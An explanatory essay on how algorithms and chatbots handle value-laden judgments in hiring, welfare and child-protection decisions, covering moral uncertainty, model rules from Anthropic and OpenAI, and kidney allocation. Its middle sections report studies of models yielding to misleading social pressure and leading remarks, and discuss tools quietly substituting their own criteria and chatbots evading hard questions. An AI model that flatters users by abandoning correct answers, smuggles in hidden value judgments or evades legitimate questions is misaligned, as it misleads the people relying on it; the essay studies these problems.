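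Rules on accuracy are rarer. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires suppliers to state their accuracy in the instructions to employers. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Such a duty could reveal more about values than a bias audit does, because a supplier has to name the outcome a tool predicts in order to state its accuracy. For example, an employer told that a tool is "80% accurate at predicting who stays a year" also learns that the tool favours applicants who seem likely to stay.

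Other recent rules concern responsibility more than disclosure. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim since 1 October 2026, and that those making mass layoffs must state in writing whether AI contributed. The federal government has moved the other way, arguing in a June 2026 memo that enforcing the law against practices with unequal effects contradicts the main federal statute on job discrimination. Mobley's age claim rests on a different statute, but *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the two sides have also argued over whether an appeals court should decide immediately if such a claim is viable.

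The criteria themselves get the least attention. New York comes closest to covering them, by requiring employers to tell applicants which qualifications and characteristics a tool assesses, but employers need not say how much each one counts. They can argue that applicants would rewrite their résumés to suit the weights if they knew them. Human recruiters do not publish their weights either, but a supplier's weights can count against the same applicant at many companies. Under the New York rule, Dana would learn that the software company's tool assesses output, teamwork, potential and likelihood of staying, but not that she came last because output counted for 35%, or that she would have come first at 41%.

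## Telling uncertainty about values from uncertainty about facts

A company that cannot choose between Dana, Eli and Farah may be missing a fact, such as how long each of them would stay. Or it may have all the facts it needs but not have decided whether output matters more than potential. If a hiring tool recommends Dana with "55% confidence", the recruiter can't tell which problem the company has. She may arrange another round of interviews when she should be asking the managers which quality matters more for the job.

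### Chance and ignorance

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as statistical uncertainty inherent in the data, and epistemic uncertainty as a model's uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Doubt about the next toss of a fair coin is aleatoric, while doubt about whether the coin is bent is epistemic and can be reduced by more tosses. A fraud score of 0.37 involves both, since more past cases would narrow its margin of error but not reveal which claimants had committed fraud.

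Neither kind of uncertainty covers the dispute over the 19-year-old's sentence for theft. Even if the judge knew for certain he would steal again, she would still have to decide whether that justifies a longer sentence.

The usual remedy for epistemic uncertainty in machine learning is more data, but the judge could not learn from any number of sentencing records whether youth reduces blame. A moral realist could still reasonably call her doubt epistemic, because she doesn't know the right answer.

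### Suppose everyone agreed on the facts

A dispute is factual if the people involved would agree on what to do once they agreed on every fact that any of them considers relevant, including what would happen under each option. If they would still disagree, the dispute is at least partly about values, and facts alone cannot settle it.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) applies the same idea to a single person. Alice has £20, which would buy her a pleasant meal out or four bed nets to protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money could do, but she is unsure whether she may spend it on the meal because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

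| Question | What agreement on the facts would settle | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Will this defendant be rearrested within two years? | The whole question | Nothing |
| What is a fair sentence for him? | What he did, and how each sentence would affect him and others | How much desert, deterrence and public safety should count |
| Is this child neglected? | How long she is alone, what she eats, how likely she is to come to harm | How much care a parent owes, and whether poverty excuses a lapse |
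| Is this applicant a good "culture fit"? | How she works, and how her colleagues would get on with her | Which of these matters, and whether it is a fair reason to reject her |

The question about rearrest is factual only as worded. "Is he high-risk?" sounds similar, but someone has to decide how likely is too likely.

"Neglect" is a mixed case because the word both describes a child's situation and condemns it. Suppose a mother works late, and her eight-year-old spends three hours alone each afternoon with a snack and a neighbour's phone number. Two caseworkers might disagree about whether this is neglect because one believes the neighbour is never home. A visit could settle that. Afterwards, one might still call the arrangement neglect, while the other calls it a sensible plan by a parent who can't afford childcare.

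Philosophers call such words thick concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues borrow the philosopher Rowan Bell's phrase "descriptive masquerade" for thick concepts that pass as pure description. People treat "obesity", for example, as a neutral label, although it carries judgments about discipline and responsibility. A ticked "neglect" box on a form can work the same way, because later readers take it as a recorded fact.

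The caseworkers therefore have to keep the disputed word "neglected" off their list of facts. If they write "the child is neglected", agreeing on the list will settle the dispute only because it includes agreeing on the judgment. It is safer to list the hours the child spent alone, the child's meals and where the neighbour was. The list also has to include facts that only one side cares about. A caseworker who thinks poverty is no excuse may never ask what the mother earns.

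The result also depends on the decision being made. Two judges with opposite views of punishment might both give a particular defendant probation, in which case their disagreement about values doesn't affect the sentence. Since nobody can get people to agree on all the facts, the answer will often be an educated guess.

### Why a question stays open

People can agree on the facts about the child at home and still find the question open for any of four reasons.

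- **Disagreement between people.** One caseworker is sure that the arrangement is neglect, and another is sure that it isn't. Neither feels uncertain, so a supervisor who asked each how confident she was would hear "very" twice.
- **One person's moral uncertainty.** A caseworker can't decide how much independence an eight-year-old should have. She would have this problem even if she worked alone.
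- **Unclear terms.** Gur-Arieh and colleagues separate ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has blurred edges. "Harmful" is ambiguous between physical, emotional and reputational harm, while "tall" is vague because no exact height makes someone tall. "Neglect" can be both. It may refer to a child's physical or emotional needs, and neither meaning fixes how many hours alone are too many.
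- **Incomparable options.** The office can help only one of two families, whose needs are very different. A caseworker may be confident that neither has the stronger claim and that their claims aren't equal, as in Chang's argument about job candidates. MacAskill and colleagues represent such a view as an incomplete ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

Mistaking one of these problems for another wastes effort. A written definition of "neglect" would help staff who merely use the word differently, but staff who disagree about what parents owe their children would argue about the definition. More reflection might help the undecided caseworker, but it may not lead them to rank the two families.

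A model's answers often vary from run to run or with the wording of the prompt. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that variation can be used to measure human disagreement, using 12 two-hour interviews with people in China. Six specialists independently judged which values, such as security, each interviewee expressed most strongly. Their agreement was 0.389 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Four language models then did the same task under several prompts.

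Variation in a model's answers was at best a moderate guide to which values divided the specialists, with a correlation of 0.46 for the best model. Another model varied about as much as the specialists overall, but over different values. The study is small, and the specialists disagreed about what the interviewees valued, not about what is valuable. Still, it gives an office little reason to rely on a chatbot's inconsistency as a warning of disagreement instead of asking people.

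Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that researchers count variation between answers as error on factual questions, but as coverage of the possibilities on questions with several reasonable answers. Many requests involve both kinds of question. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should get the same facts about drug interactions every time, along with a range of possible treatments. Coverage across repeated runs also doesn't help a person who asks once. If a chatbot answers "neglect" in six runs out of ten, a caseworker who asks once sees only one answer.

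### Can moral uncertainty have a probability?

MacAskill and colleagues think people should hold moral views with degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences. They argue that ethics is difficult and that equally thoughtful people disagree about it. People are also overconfident in almost every field where researchers can check. In work they cite, people who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. They accept that nobody can check moral confidence directly in this way, because a fundamental moral truth does not vary from case to case, so there is no frequency to count. But someone who is 99% confident in a moral theory and abandons it a year later was probably too confident.

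Their case for using these credences in decisions starts with an example of uncertainty about facts. A patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug completely cures the first condition but kills a patient with the second, and another drug does the reverse. A third drug almost cures either condition. The doctor should choose the third, even though she knows it is not the best drug for whichever condition he has, because the wrong choice between the other two would kill him.

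They argue that moral doubt works similarly. Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better if she is wrong and no worse if she is right, so it seems inappropriate for her to order the foie gras.

Where moral theories supply suitable numbers, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. If c(T) is a person's credence in theory T,

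expected choiceworthiness of A = Σ c(T) × (choiceworthiness of A according to T).

Take the claimant who reported a new job six weeks late. Suppose the penalty is smaller than the overpayment, but she didn't know that she had to report the job. On Maya's view the penalty is fair, and on Tom's it is not. A caseworker has a credence of 0.6 in Maya's view and 0.4 in Tom's. She gives "no penalty" a value of 0 on both views, and gives the penalty +10 on Maya's and −30 on Tom's:

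0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = −6.

She should waive the penalty, although she thinks that it is probably fair.

Tom's view might imply that this penalty is three times as bad as some other injustice, but it does not determine how the 30 compares with a 10 on Maya's view. The caseworker can divide all the numbers on Tom's view by three without changing the view, because every comparison within it stays the same. The penalty then has a value of −10 on his view, and the total becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2. She should now impose the penalty, even though the views and her credences have not changed.

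The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and reports that some philosophers, including Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden, consider it insoluble. The two numbers here come from rival sets of values, whereas an official who sets a fraud threshold has an easier task because she weighs two kinds of error by her own values.

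Philosophers have proposed several solutions, one of which is to use what the theories have in common. If two theories agree on how much a person's welfare matters and differ only on whether beauty matters too, the value of welfare can set the scale for both. This doesn't help much with theories that share less, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. Another proposal is that all moral theories measure choiceworthiness on a single universal scale, but it isn't obvious that they do.

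A third approach puts the theories on a common scale before weighting them by credence. Ted Lockhart makes the gap between the best and worst available options the same size on every theory. For the caseworker, the penalty is then worth +1 on Maya's view and −1 on Tom's, a total of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. With two views and two options, this method always gives the same answer as the more likely view, so it ignores the stakes, which were the reason for doing the calculation. A later version gives every theory the same variance over all possible options, but someone then has to decide how to weight infinitely many options.

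Some theories have no such numbers. In Kantian ethics, an act is wrong if it violates a moral law, and there is no figure for how much worse murder is than lying. When theories can at least rank the options, some philosophers treat each theory as a voter and combine the rankings with a voting method. Others, such as Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, argue that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on the person's moral credences. They may be right, but the caseworker has to decide about the penalty without knowing which principles are true.

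MacAskill and colleagues avoid much of the charge of false precision because they say that credences need not be exact, and they use other methods where theories only rank options or cannot be compared. Jane can choose the risotto without any numbers. The caseworker can also use the calculation in reverse. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty comes out ahead only if the injustice on Tom's view weighs less than 1.5 times as much as the gain on Maya's, and she can ask herself whether she believes that. But a program that displayed "−6" would be falsely precise, since a different and equally permissible scale gives +2.

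A credence is also a particular person's degree of belief. If 60% of a city's councillors are certain that Maya is right and the rest are certain that Tom is, no councillor has a credence of 0.6.

### When a model picks one meaning

A chatbot that answers "Is this child neglected?" with a plain yes is another case of ambiguity collapse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that the model bypasses the deliberation and argument people normally use to choose between legitimate meanings. They don't object to every case, because a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful.

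People also pick meanings, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ in three ways. A single model applies its reading of a word to an enormous number of requests. Users might argue with a colleague's reading, but they are more likely to take a model's polished prose as the final answer. And a model's reading lacks the identifiable author and the way to appeal that usually exist when a court or an agency interprets a word.

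In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue under a law against library books that depict "sex acts", instead of reviewing each book by hand. The Bible is a borderline case, since some passages allude to sex acts. If the chatbot answers "yes" or "no", a librarian who reads only that answer won't learn that the classification is debatable.

Normative smuggling is the related risk that a model's criteria replace the user's reasons while the result looks neutral. Some recruitment tools let employers describe the person they want in broad terms, such as "strong culture fit", and then return scores and a shortlist. A manager might want someone who would shake up a complacent team, while the tool gives higher scores to people who resemble the current staff. She may believe the scores are objective. This is a form of laundering because she passes on value judgments as fact,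 without knowing whose they are.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain why trusting the answers that several models share can mislead. They discuss an experiment in which He and colleagues had a panel of models apply rules from the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses in training. The models disagreed about what benefits humanity in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues treated this as inconsistency and proposed tighter rules, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that several moral positions are reasonable. They suggest that full agreement might be more troubling, because it would make one reading look like the only correct one. A few companies build the leading models, and many products run on the same ones, so products that agree may be repeating a single interpretation.

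Whether models agree is weak evidence of whether people do. Models can differ because one has made a mistake or reacted to an irrelevant phrase, so the 85% figure does not show how many of those scenarios reasonable people would dispute.

### How steady are models' moral judgments?

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how much irrelevant changes matter. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, all now old, assigned the blame. The researchers then changed how the story was told or how they asked for the verdict.

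| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| The narration, for example from "I" to "the main person" | 24.3% |
| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The place of the instructions, moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
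| The request, with no instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

The last three figures come from a sample of 100 unaltered posts. The 55% figure is the least reliable, because another model had to sort free-form advice into verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample of that advice agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

One man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, because caffeine often made her anxious. At first, three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

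This experiment assumes only that a verdict should stay the same if nothing morally relevant has changed, so it needs no list of correct verdicts. That assumption is open to some dispute because, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge, a new point of view can alter how readers see someone's intentions. A verdict that changes when only the instructions move is harder to excuse, since the story stays word for word the same. Consistency doesn't make a verdict correct, because a model that blamed the narrator every time would be perfectly consistent. Repeating a question is also a poor check of whether a verdict will stay the same when the prompt changes. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three identical runs for 96% of the posts, but changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved.

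Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how pressure, rather than wording, affects models' answers. Nine older models answered 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. The researchers then asked again with a note claiming that experts or a large majority favoured one option. Under the strongest misleading notes, the models changed an average of 37.1% of their correct moral answers and 31.8% of their correct factual ones. The paper's text says that moral answers were more vulnerable in all nine models, but its table shows this in seven. The other two, both small Llama models, changed their correct factual answers more often.

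Kim and Flanigan also claim that models can't tell good moral advice from bad. On factual questions, notes that pointed to the right answer changed 40.2% of wrong answers and worked better than misleading notes. On moral questions, they changed 36.8%, almost the same rate as misleading notes.

This comparison depends on the labels in ETHICS, a published set of moral questions, which the researchers used as a reference and not as moral truth. Before any pressure, the models matched those labels 50.3% of the time, about as often as random guessing would, so the split between their "right" and "wrong" answers was close to random. Misleading notes told the models to switch from right answers, and helpful notes told them to switch from wrong ones. With a near-random split, both kinds of note should work about equally often whatever the models understand about ethics, so the near-equality would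 be expected anyway.

The finding that models give way more often on moral questions, on average, is somewhat better supported. The difference persisted among answers to which the models had given a probability above 90%, although only seven models supplied such figures. When the models were asked for a sentence or two of reasoning first, the share of correct moral answers they abandoned rose to 50.7%.

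Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache propose a different format for models to report uncertainty. They asked four older OpenAI models to rate statements separately for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, without requiring the three numbers to add up to 1. One statement was "The number of stars in the universe is even", and another was that lying to save an innocent life is both right and wrong. When the numbers had to add up to 1, the average figure for "uncertain" was about 0.5 for both statements. Without that requirement, indeterminacy was 0.87 for the stars and 0.53 for the lie, and the lie also scored fairly high on both truth and falsity. A format that separated ignorance from moral conflict in this way would be valuable.

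The evidence for it is thin. The experiment used only five statements, and collected 100 answers by repeating them. In 66% of the answers, the three numbers added up to more than 1. Three numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 do so five times out of six, or 83% of the time, so the models did this less often than chance. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache wrongly give the chance rate as 50%. The prompt had also told the models that the numbers need not add up to 1. The statement about lying stood out, with totals above 1 in 19 of its 20 answers, but it already contains the words "right and wrong at the same time", so the models may only have been repeating the conflict they were given.

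## How a system should signal that a question turns on values

A caseworker pastes a file into a chatbot and asks it to rate a mother's fitness as a parent from 0 to 100. The mother works late and leaves her eight-year-old alone for three hours with a neighbour's phone number. The simplest reply is a single number, such as 63.

Suppose, generously, that 63 comes from a calculation someone could inspect. The mother gets 30 for supervision, 70 for daily care such as meals and schooling, and 90 for warmth, which average 63. The supervision mark is provisional because nobody has checked whether the neighbour is ever home. It would rise to 45 if she usually is and fall to 15 if she never is. The caseworker could receive this same assessment in six forms.

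| Form | Rewritten answer | What the caseworker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare score | 63 | That the mother is somewhat above the middle of an undefined scale |
| Range | 58 to 68, depending on whether the neighbour is usually home | Which fact to check, and how much it could change the score |
| Score with its assumptions | 63, if supervision, daily care and warmth count equally | What the number rewards, so that she can object to it |
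| Several weightings | 50 if supervision counts for 60%, 63 if all three count equally, 74 if warmth counts for 60% | That the weights matter more here than the missing fact |
| Several readings of "fit" | Keeps the child from serious harm: probably. Does what anyone could expect on her income and hours: yes. Meets a rule against leaving under-tens alone: no | That she and her colleagues may be answering different questions |
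| No single number | No overall rating. Check whether the neighbour is home. The office has to decide how long an eight-year-old may be alone | What to find out, and what somebody has to decide |

A range helps only if it reflects only uncertainty about the facts. If a system reported "50 to 74" to cover the three weightings, a caseworker might mistake that for a margin of error and look for more evidence about the mother instead of asking about the weights.

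The system can state its assumptions in one line, but she still sees only one set of weights and may assume it is the normal one. Showing several weightings avoids this, although whoever picks them can make a question look more settled than it is. If the system had tried only 30% and 40% as the weight for supervision, with the rest split evenly, the scores would have been 65 and 60. Every weighting also relies on the same three marks, and giving a supervision mark of 30 for three hours alone is already a judgment about what an eight-year-old needs.

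Separate readings suit an office whose staff mean different things by "fit". Declining to give a number is useful when the answer then lists what to check and decide, as in the table. Replying only "I can't assess that" doesn't help the caseworker.

If she has to act, seeing the facts and the weights together helps her most. Suppose the office visits every family that scores below 60.

| | Neighbour usually home | Neighbour never home |
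|---|---|---|
| Supervision counts for 60% | 59 | 41 |
| All three count equally | 68 | 58 |
| Warmth counts for 60% | 77 | 71 |

The table's columns differ over a fact and its rows over values, so it applies the agreed-facts test to one family. If supervision counts most, the office should visit whatever the neighbour's habits are, and if warmth counts most, it should not visit in either case. Ringing the neighbour before deciding makes sense only if the two are weighted equally. If the office visited only families scoring below 40, none of the six scores would lead to a visit, and a warning about values would make no difference to this family.

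### What admitting doubt does to trust

Institutions sometimes avoid admitting uncertainty because they expect that doing so would make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first experiment, participants read a figure for unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and some saw a statement that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

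Trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the sentence lowered trust by a statistically significant amount. When the researchers pooled the four experiments, ranges did reduce trust in the number, by only 0.15 standard deviations compared with 0.55 for the sentence. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figures. The 1,531 BBC readers also noticed the uncertainty when an unemployment rate of 3.9% came with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, and trusted the figure about as much as other readers did.

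In the same study, adding the word "estimated" did not make people see a number as more uncertain. The width of a range also made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed, even when one range was four times as wide as another. A caseworker might therefore react to "58 to 68" and "41 to 77" in much the same way unless the screen explains what the difference means for her decision.

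These are averages, and some people react badly to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in a group of earlier studies, 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as the opposite. A follow-up to the 2020 experiments, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, again found that admitting uncertainty without quantifying it lowered trust in the information more than giving a range did. It advises communicators not to replace a known range with a general statement that there is "some uncertainty".

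Lower trust is sometimes the right result. If a fitness score of 63 rests on weights nobody chose, the caseworker should trust it less. It matters more whether a signal helps people rely on good answers and question bad ones, which experiments with language models have begun to measure. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

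In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. Rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. In another experiment that year, with 308 participants, Kim's group found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the answer came with sources.

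All of these experiments used questions with right answers, so the researchers could count how often a signal steered people away from a mistake. None tested a signal that a question depends on values, and no published experiment seems to have done so with officials in a court, welfare agency or personnel department. It is unknown whether a caseworker who sees the six scores would think harder about supervision and warmth or just pick the row that suits her.

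A county could find out by giving some teams a single score and others the table, much as Douglas County gave a score to only some of its teams. Researchers would have to record what the teams discussed as well as what they decided, because no decision could be counted as correct. Until someone does this, the trust experiments offer only an analogy. In those experiments, vague admissions of doubt reduced trust the most and gave readers the least information. "This score involves value judgments" is similarly vague, while "59 if supervision counts most, 77 if warmth does" shows the caseworker which judgment is involved and how much it changes the score.

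### What the rules for Claude and ChatGPT ask

Companies that build chatbots publish rules for how their models should express confidence and handle contested questions. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should be calibrated, admit when it doesn't know something, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. On contested questions, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral wording, and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion. Claude should still answer plainly on questions such as the shape of the earth.

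Anthropic therefore has separate rules for the two subjects, but it does not fully separate the two kinds of doubt. Its rules call for the same reticence whether values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, although a caseworker needs to know which applies. The constitution also asks Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty across different ethical views. This is sensible as advice to be humble, but there is no agreed set of correct answers to test it against.

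The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, sets different defaults for factual and moral questions (OpenAI, 2025). For factual questions, ChatGPT should give the position with the strongest scientific support. For moral ones, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But it should say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

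Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Express uncertainty" as separate rules in an earlier 2025 version of the spec. The first is a default that users can explicitly override, while the second is a weaker guideline that can give way to context. OpenAI explained the uncertainty guideline by ranking outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking suits questions that have an agreed answer, which a rating of a parent's fitness does not.

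In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October it reorganised the whole Spec around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a way to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that being truthful about uncertainty now falls under the value of honesty and transparency. Helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves falls under human agency. The Spec therefore still treats confidence separately from respect for people's own choices.

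In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model should raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

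A model can more easily recognise that the rule on moral questions applies to "Should euthanasia be legal?" than to "Rate this parent's fitness from 0 to 100", which looks like a request for a measurement. The October 2025 Spec does discuss a rating, in which a user asks for a score from 1 to 5 for a proof of Pythagoras' theorem, and the model should give Mike and Maria the same score for the same proof. Equal treatment is just as important for parents, but a chatbot that gave every mother in this situation 63 would pass that test without telling anyone how much weight it had given to supervision.

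### Building the signal in

Developers can train a model to flag doubts about facts. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure. A right answer without the marker earned 5 points, a right answer with it 3.5, a wrong answer with it 0 and a wrong answer without it −2. If q is the chance that the answer is right, using the marker earns 3.5q on average and leaving it out earns

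5q − 2(1 − q) = 7q − 2.

Using the marker therefore raises the expected reward when q is below 4/7, or about 57%. On six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38% to 59%, and accuracy also improved. The 57% threshold is itself a value judgment, because it depends on how heavily the researchers chose to penalize an unmarked wrong answer.

This training needs an answer key, so it would need to be adapted for contested questions. A developer could instead reward a model for flagging questions on which surveys show that informed people disagree, but would have to decide how much disagreement is enough to warrant a flag.

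Treating doubt about values as just another level of uncertainty would work badly. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) proposes a program that sorts a model's answers by uncertainty. At low uncertainty, the user gets a full answer with a disclaimer; at medium, a partial answer and a reference; and at high, a warning and advice to consult an expert. The program could judge the level by how much the model's answers vary when the question is repeated. If a chatbot returned 63 every time, the caseworker would get the full answer, however arbitrary the weights. If the ratings varied widely, the program would advise her to consult an expert, who might know more about children but would have no special authority over how much independence they should have.

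Gur-Arieh and colleagues sketch remedies for ambiguity collapse but have not tested them. In training, developers could reward a model for listing the possible readings of a question or asking which one the user means. A chatbot that asked the caseworker "Do you mean danger now, or the general standard of care?" would have prevented some of the confusion about "fit".

Institutions could use Wilner's method for enforcing content rules, in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the case goes back to the people who wrote the policy. A county could do this with its definition of neglect. Conflicting verdicts would be good evidence that the definition needs work, but matching verdicts would prove little, since a model can apply the same unstated weights under every paraphrase. A more speculative idea is to have the model compare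 a new case with past ones, such as whether a mother is more like a parent the county investigated or one it left alone. That would make the model's standard easier to challenge, but it would also carry over any prejudice in the county's earlier decisions.

Other proposals would change the interface. It could show several interpretations side by side, with short reasons, or let the user switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives". Users could also ask for a stricter or more permissive reading. When a request leaves something open, the system could display the choice it would otherwise make without telling the user. The caseworker, for example, might see three sliders for supervision, daily care and warmth. The designers would still have to choose where the sliders start, and busy people often leave such settings unchanged.

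### Evasion, false balance and routine warnings

A chatbot that answers every hard question with "it depends on your values" is not useful, and the answer may serve to protect its developer from complaints. The October 2025 Model Spec counts refusing to engage with controversial topics as a possible way of steering users. The six scores commit the system to definite claims about what follows from each set of weights. A supervisor could show that one of these claims was wrong, so the scores are not evasive in this sense.

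Laying out both sides can also mislead. If a father burns his child with cigarettes, no reasonable weighting of his other qualities makes this acceptable, and a system that offered such a weighting would misrepresent moral opinion. Anthropic's constitution also warns against false balance, and OpenAI's exception for slavery and genocide has the same purpose. It is hard, though, to decide which questions count as settled. Sweden banned smacking in 1979, while American parents may still legally do it. A chatbot's developer has to treat the question of smacking as settled or contested, or let the answer vary by country. Within an institution the law often helps, because a system can tell a caseworker what she must treat as abuse where she works and separately note that people disagree about whether the law is right.

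Caseworkers also need to decide, often quickly. Someone with 40 reports can't debate the meaning of parenthood for each one. But the office can choose its weights in advance, and the system can apply them and add a note only when another reasonable weighting would change the action. If that happened in four of the 40 cases, she could take those four to a supervisor and handle the rest as usual. This fits the new Model Spec's approach of raising a consideration and leaving the decision to the user.

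Selective notes would also help with the last problem, that people stop reading warnings they see every day. Wisconsin's cautions about COMPAS go on every report that contains a score, so a judge soon knows them by heart. In medicine, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts on their computers. Many of those alerts were unimportant and doctors were right to override them, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an alert that matters.

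With fewer warnings, staff may come to think that a score without one involves no value judgment. The number of unflagged cases, 36, also depends on the office's cut-off and on which alternative weightings it considered reasonable. The office should therefore publish both and check from time to time whether a wider set of weightings would flag many more families.

### Who should set the weights?

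If each caseworker set the sliders to suit her own views, two families in the same position would get different treatment. The developer could set them instead, but then families in hundreds of counties would live under weights that none of their representatives chose. OpenAI used public input when it revised its Model Spec in September 2025, but general advice on how a chatbot should behave isn't enough to decide how one county should weigh supervision against warmth. That leaves the county, which at least answers to local voters but still needs a way to decide.

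Americans have argued in public over a scoring formula with even higher stakes. Far more people need a kidney transplant than there are kidneys from dead donors, so a national network ranks the patients. For years it ranked them mostly by how long they had waited. In the 2000s, a committee of the network considered giving weight to how many years a transplant would likely add to a patient's life. David Robinson tells the story in his 2022 book *Voices in the Code*.

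Two invented patients show the conflict. One is 30, would gain 15 years from a transplant and has waited one year. The other is 60, would gain five years and has waited six. If a formula gives one point for each year gained and w points for each year waited, the younger patient gets 15 + w and the older one 5 + 6w. The younger patient goes first if w is below 2, and the older one if it is above 2. Doctors can improve the estimates of 15 and five years, but they have no special knowledge of what w should be.

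The committee published its ideas, released simulations of who would gain and lose, and held public meetings where patients and doctors spoke. Older patients and their supporters objected that the plan would push them down the list. A later proposal would have matched most kidneys to patients close to the donor's age, but the network dropped it over concerns that it would break federal age discrimination law. The compromise that took effect in December 2014 uses expected survival mainly for the best 20% of kidneys, which go preferentially to the 20% of patients likely to live longest with a transplant. Waiting time still counts heavily for the other kidneys. The network also began to count waiting time from the start of dialysis, even for patients who joined the list later, which helped people whose doctors had been slow to refer them.

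The process was slow, taking about a decade, and transplant professionals had a much larger part in it than most patients could. During years of argument over how much waiting time should count, it also missed an adjustment in a laboratory test that delayed when some patients' waiting time began. Patients not yet on dialysis could start building up waiting time once their estimated kidney function fell to 20, on a scale where about 100 is healthy. Many laboratories used an equation that raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 therefore got a result of almost 21 and could not yet start building up waiting time. The network banned the adjustment in 2022 and then ordered hospitals to correct the affected patients' waiting times. The Associated Press reported that by March 2024 more than 14,000 Black patients had received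 extra time, averaging about two years.

Public argument changed the kidney formula, and patients could see which principle had been favoured and by how much. A county that wanted to copy the process for child welfare would have to publish the marks as well as the weights, because another adjustment of this kind could go unnoticed in the marks. It would also have to find a way to hear from parents under investigation, who have good reason to keep quiet and are harder to organise than patients and surgeons.

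The two cases also differ in whether a ranking is needed. As long as kidneys are scarce, somebody has to decide which patient goes first, so people who dislike the formula have to propose another way of choosing. A county has to decide whether to visit a mother and whether she needs help with childcare, but it can do both without rating her fitness from 0 to 100. Parents could reasonably tell the county not to score them at all, as members of Amsterdam's Participation Council did over Smart Check, but a consultation that asked them only about the weights would give them no way to say so.
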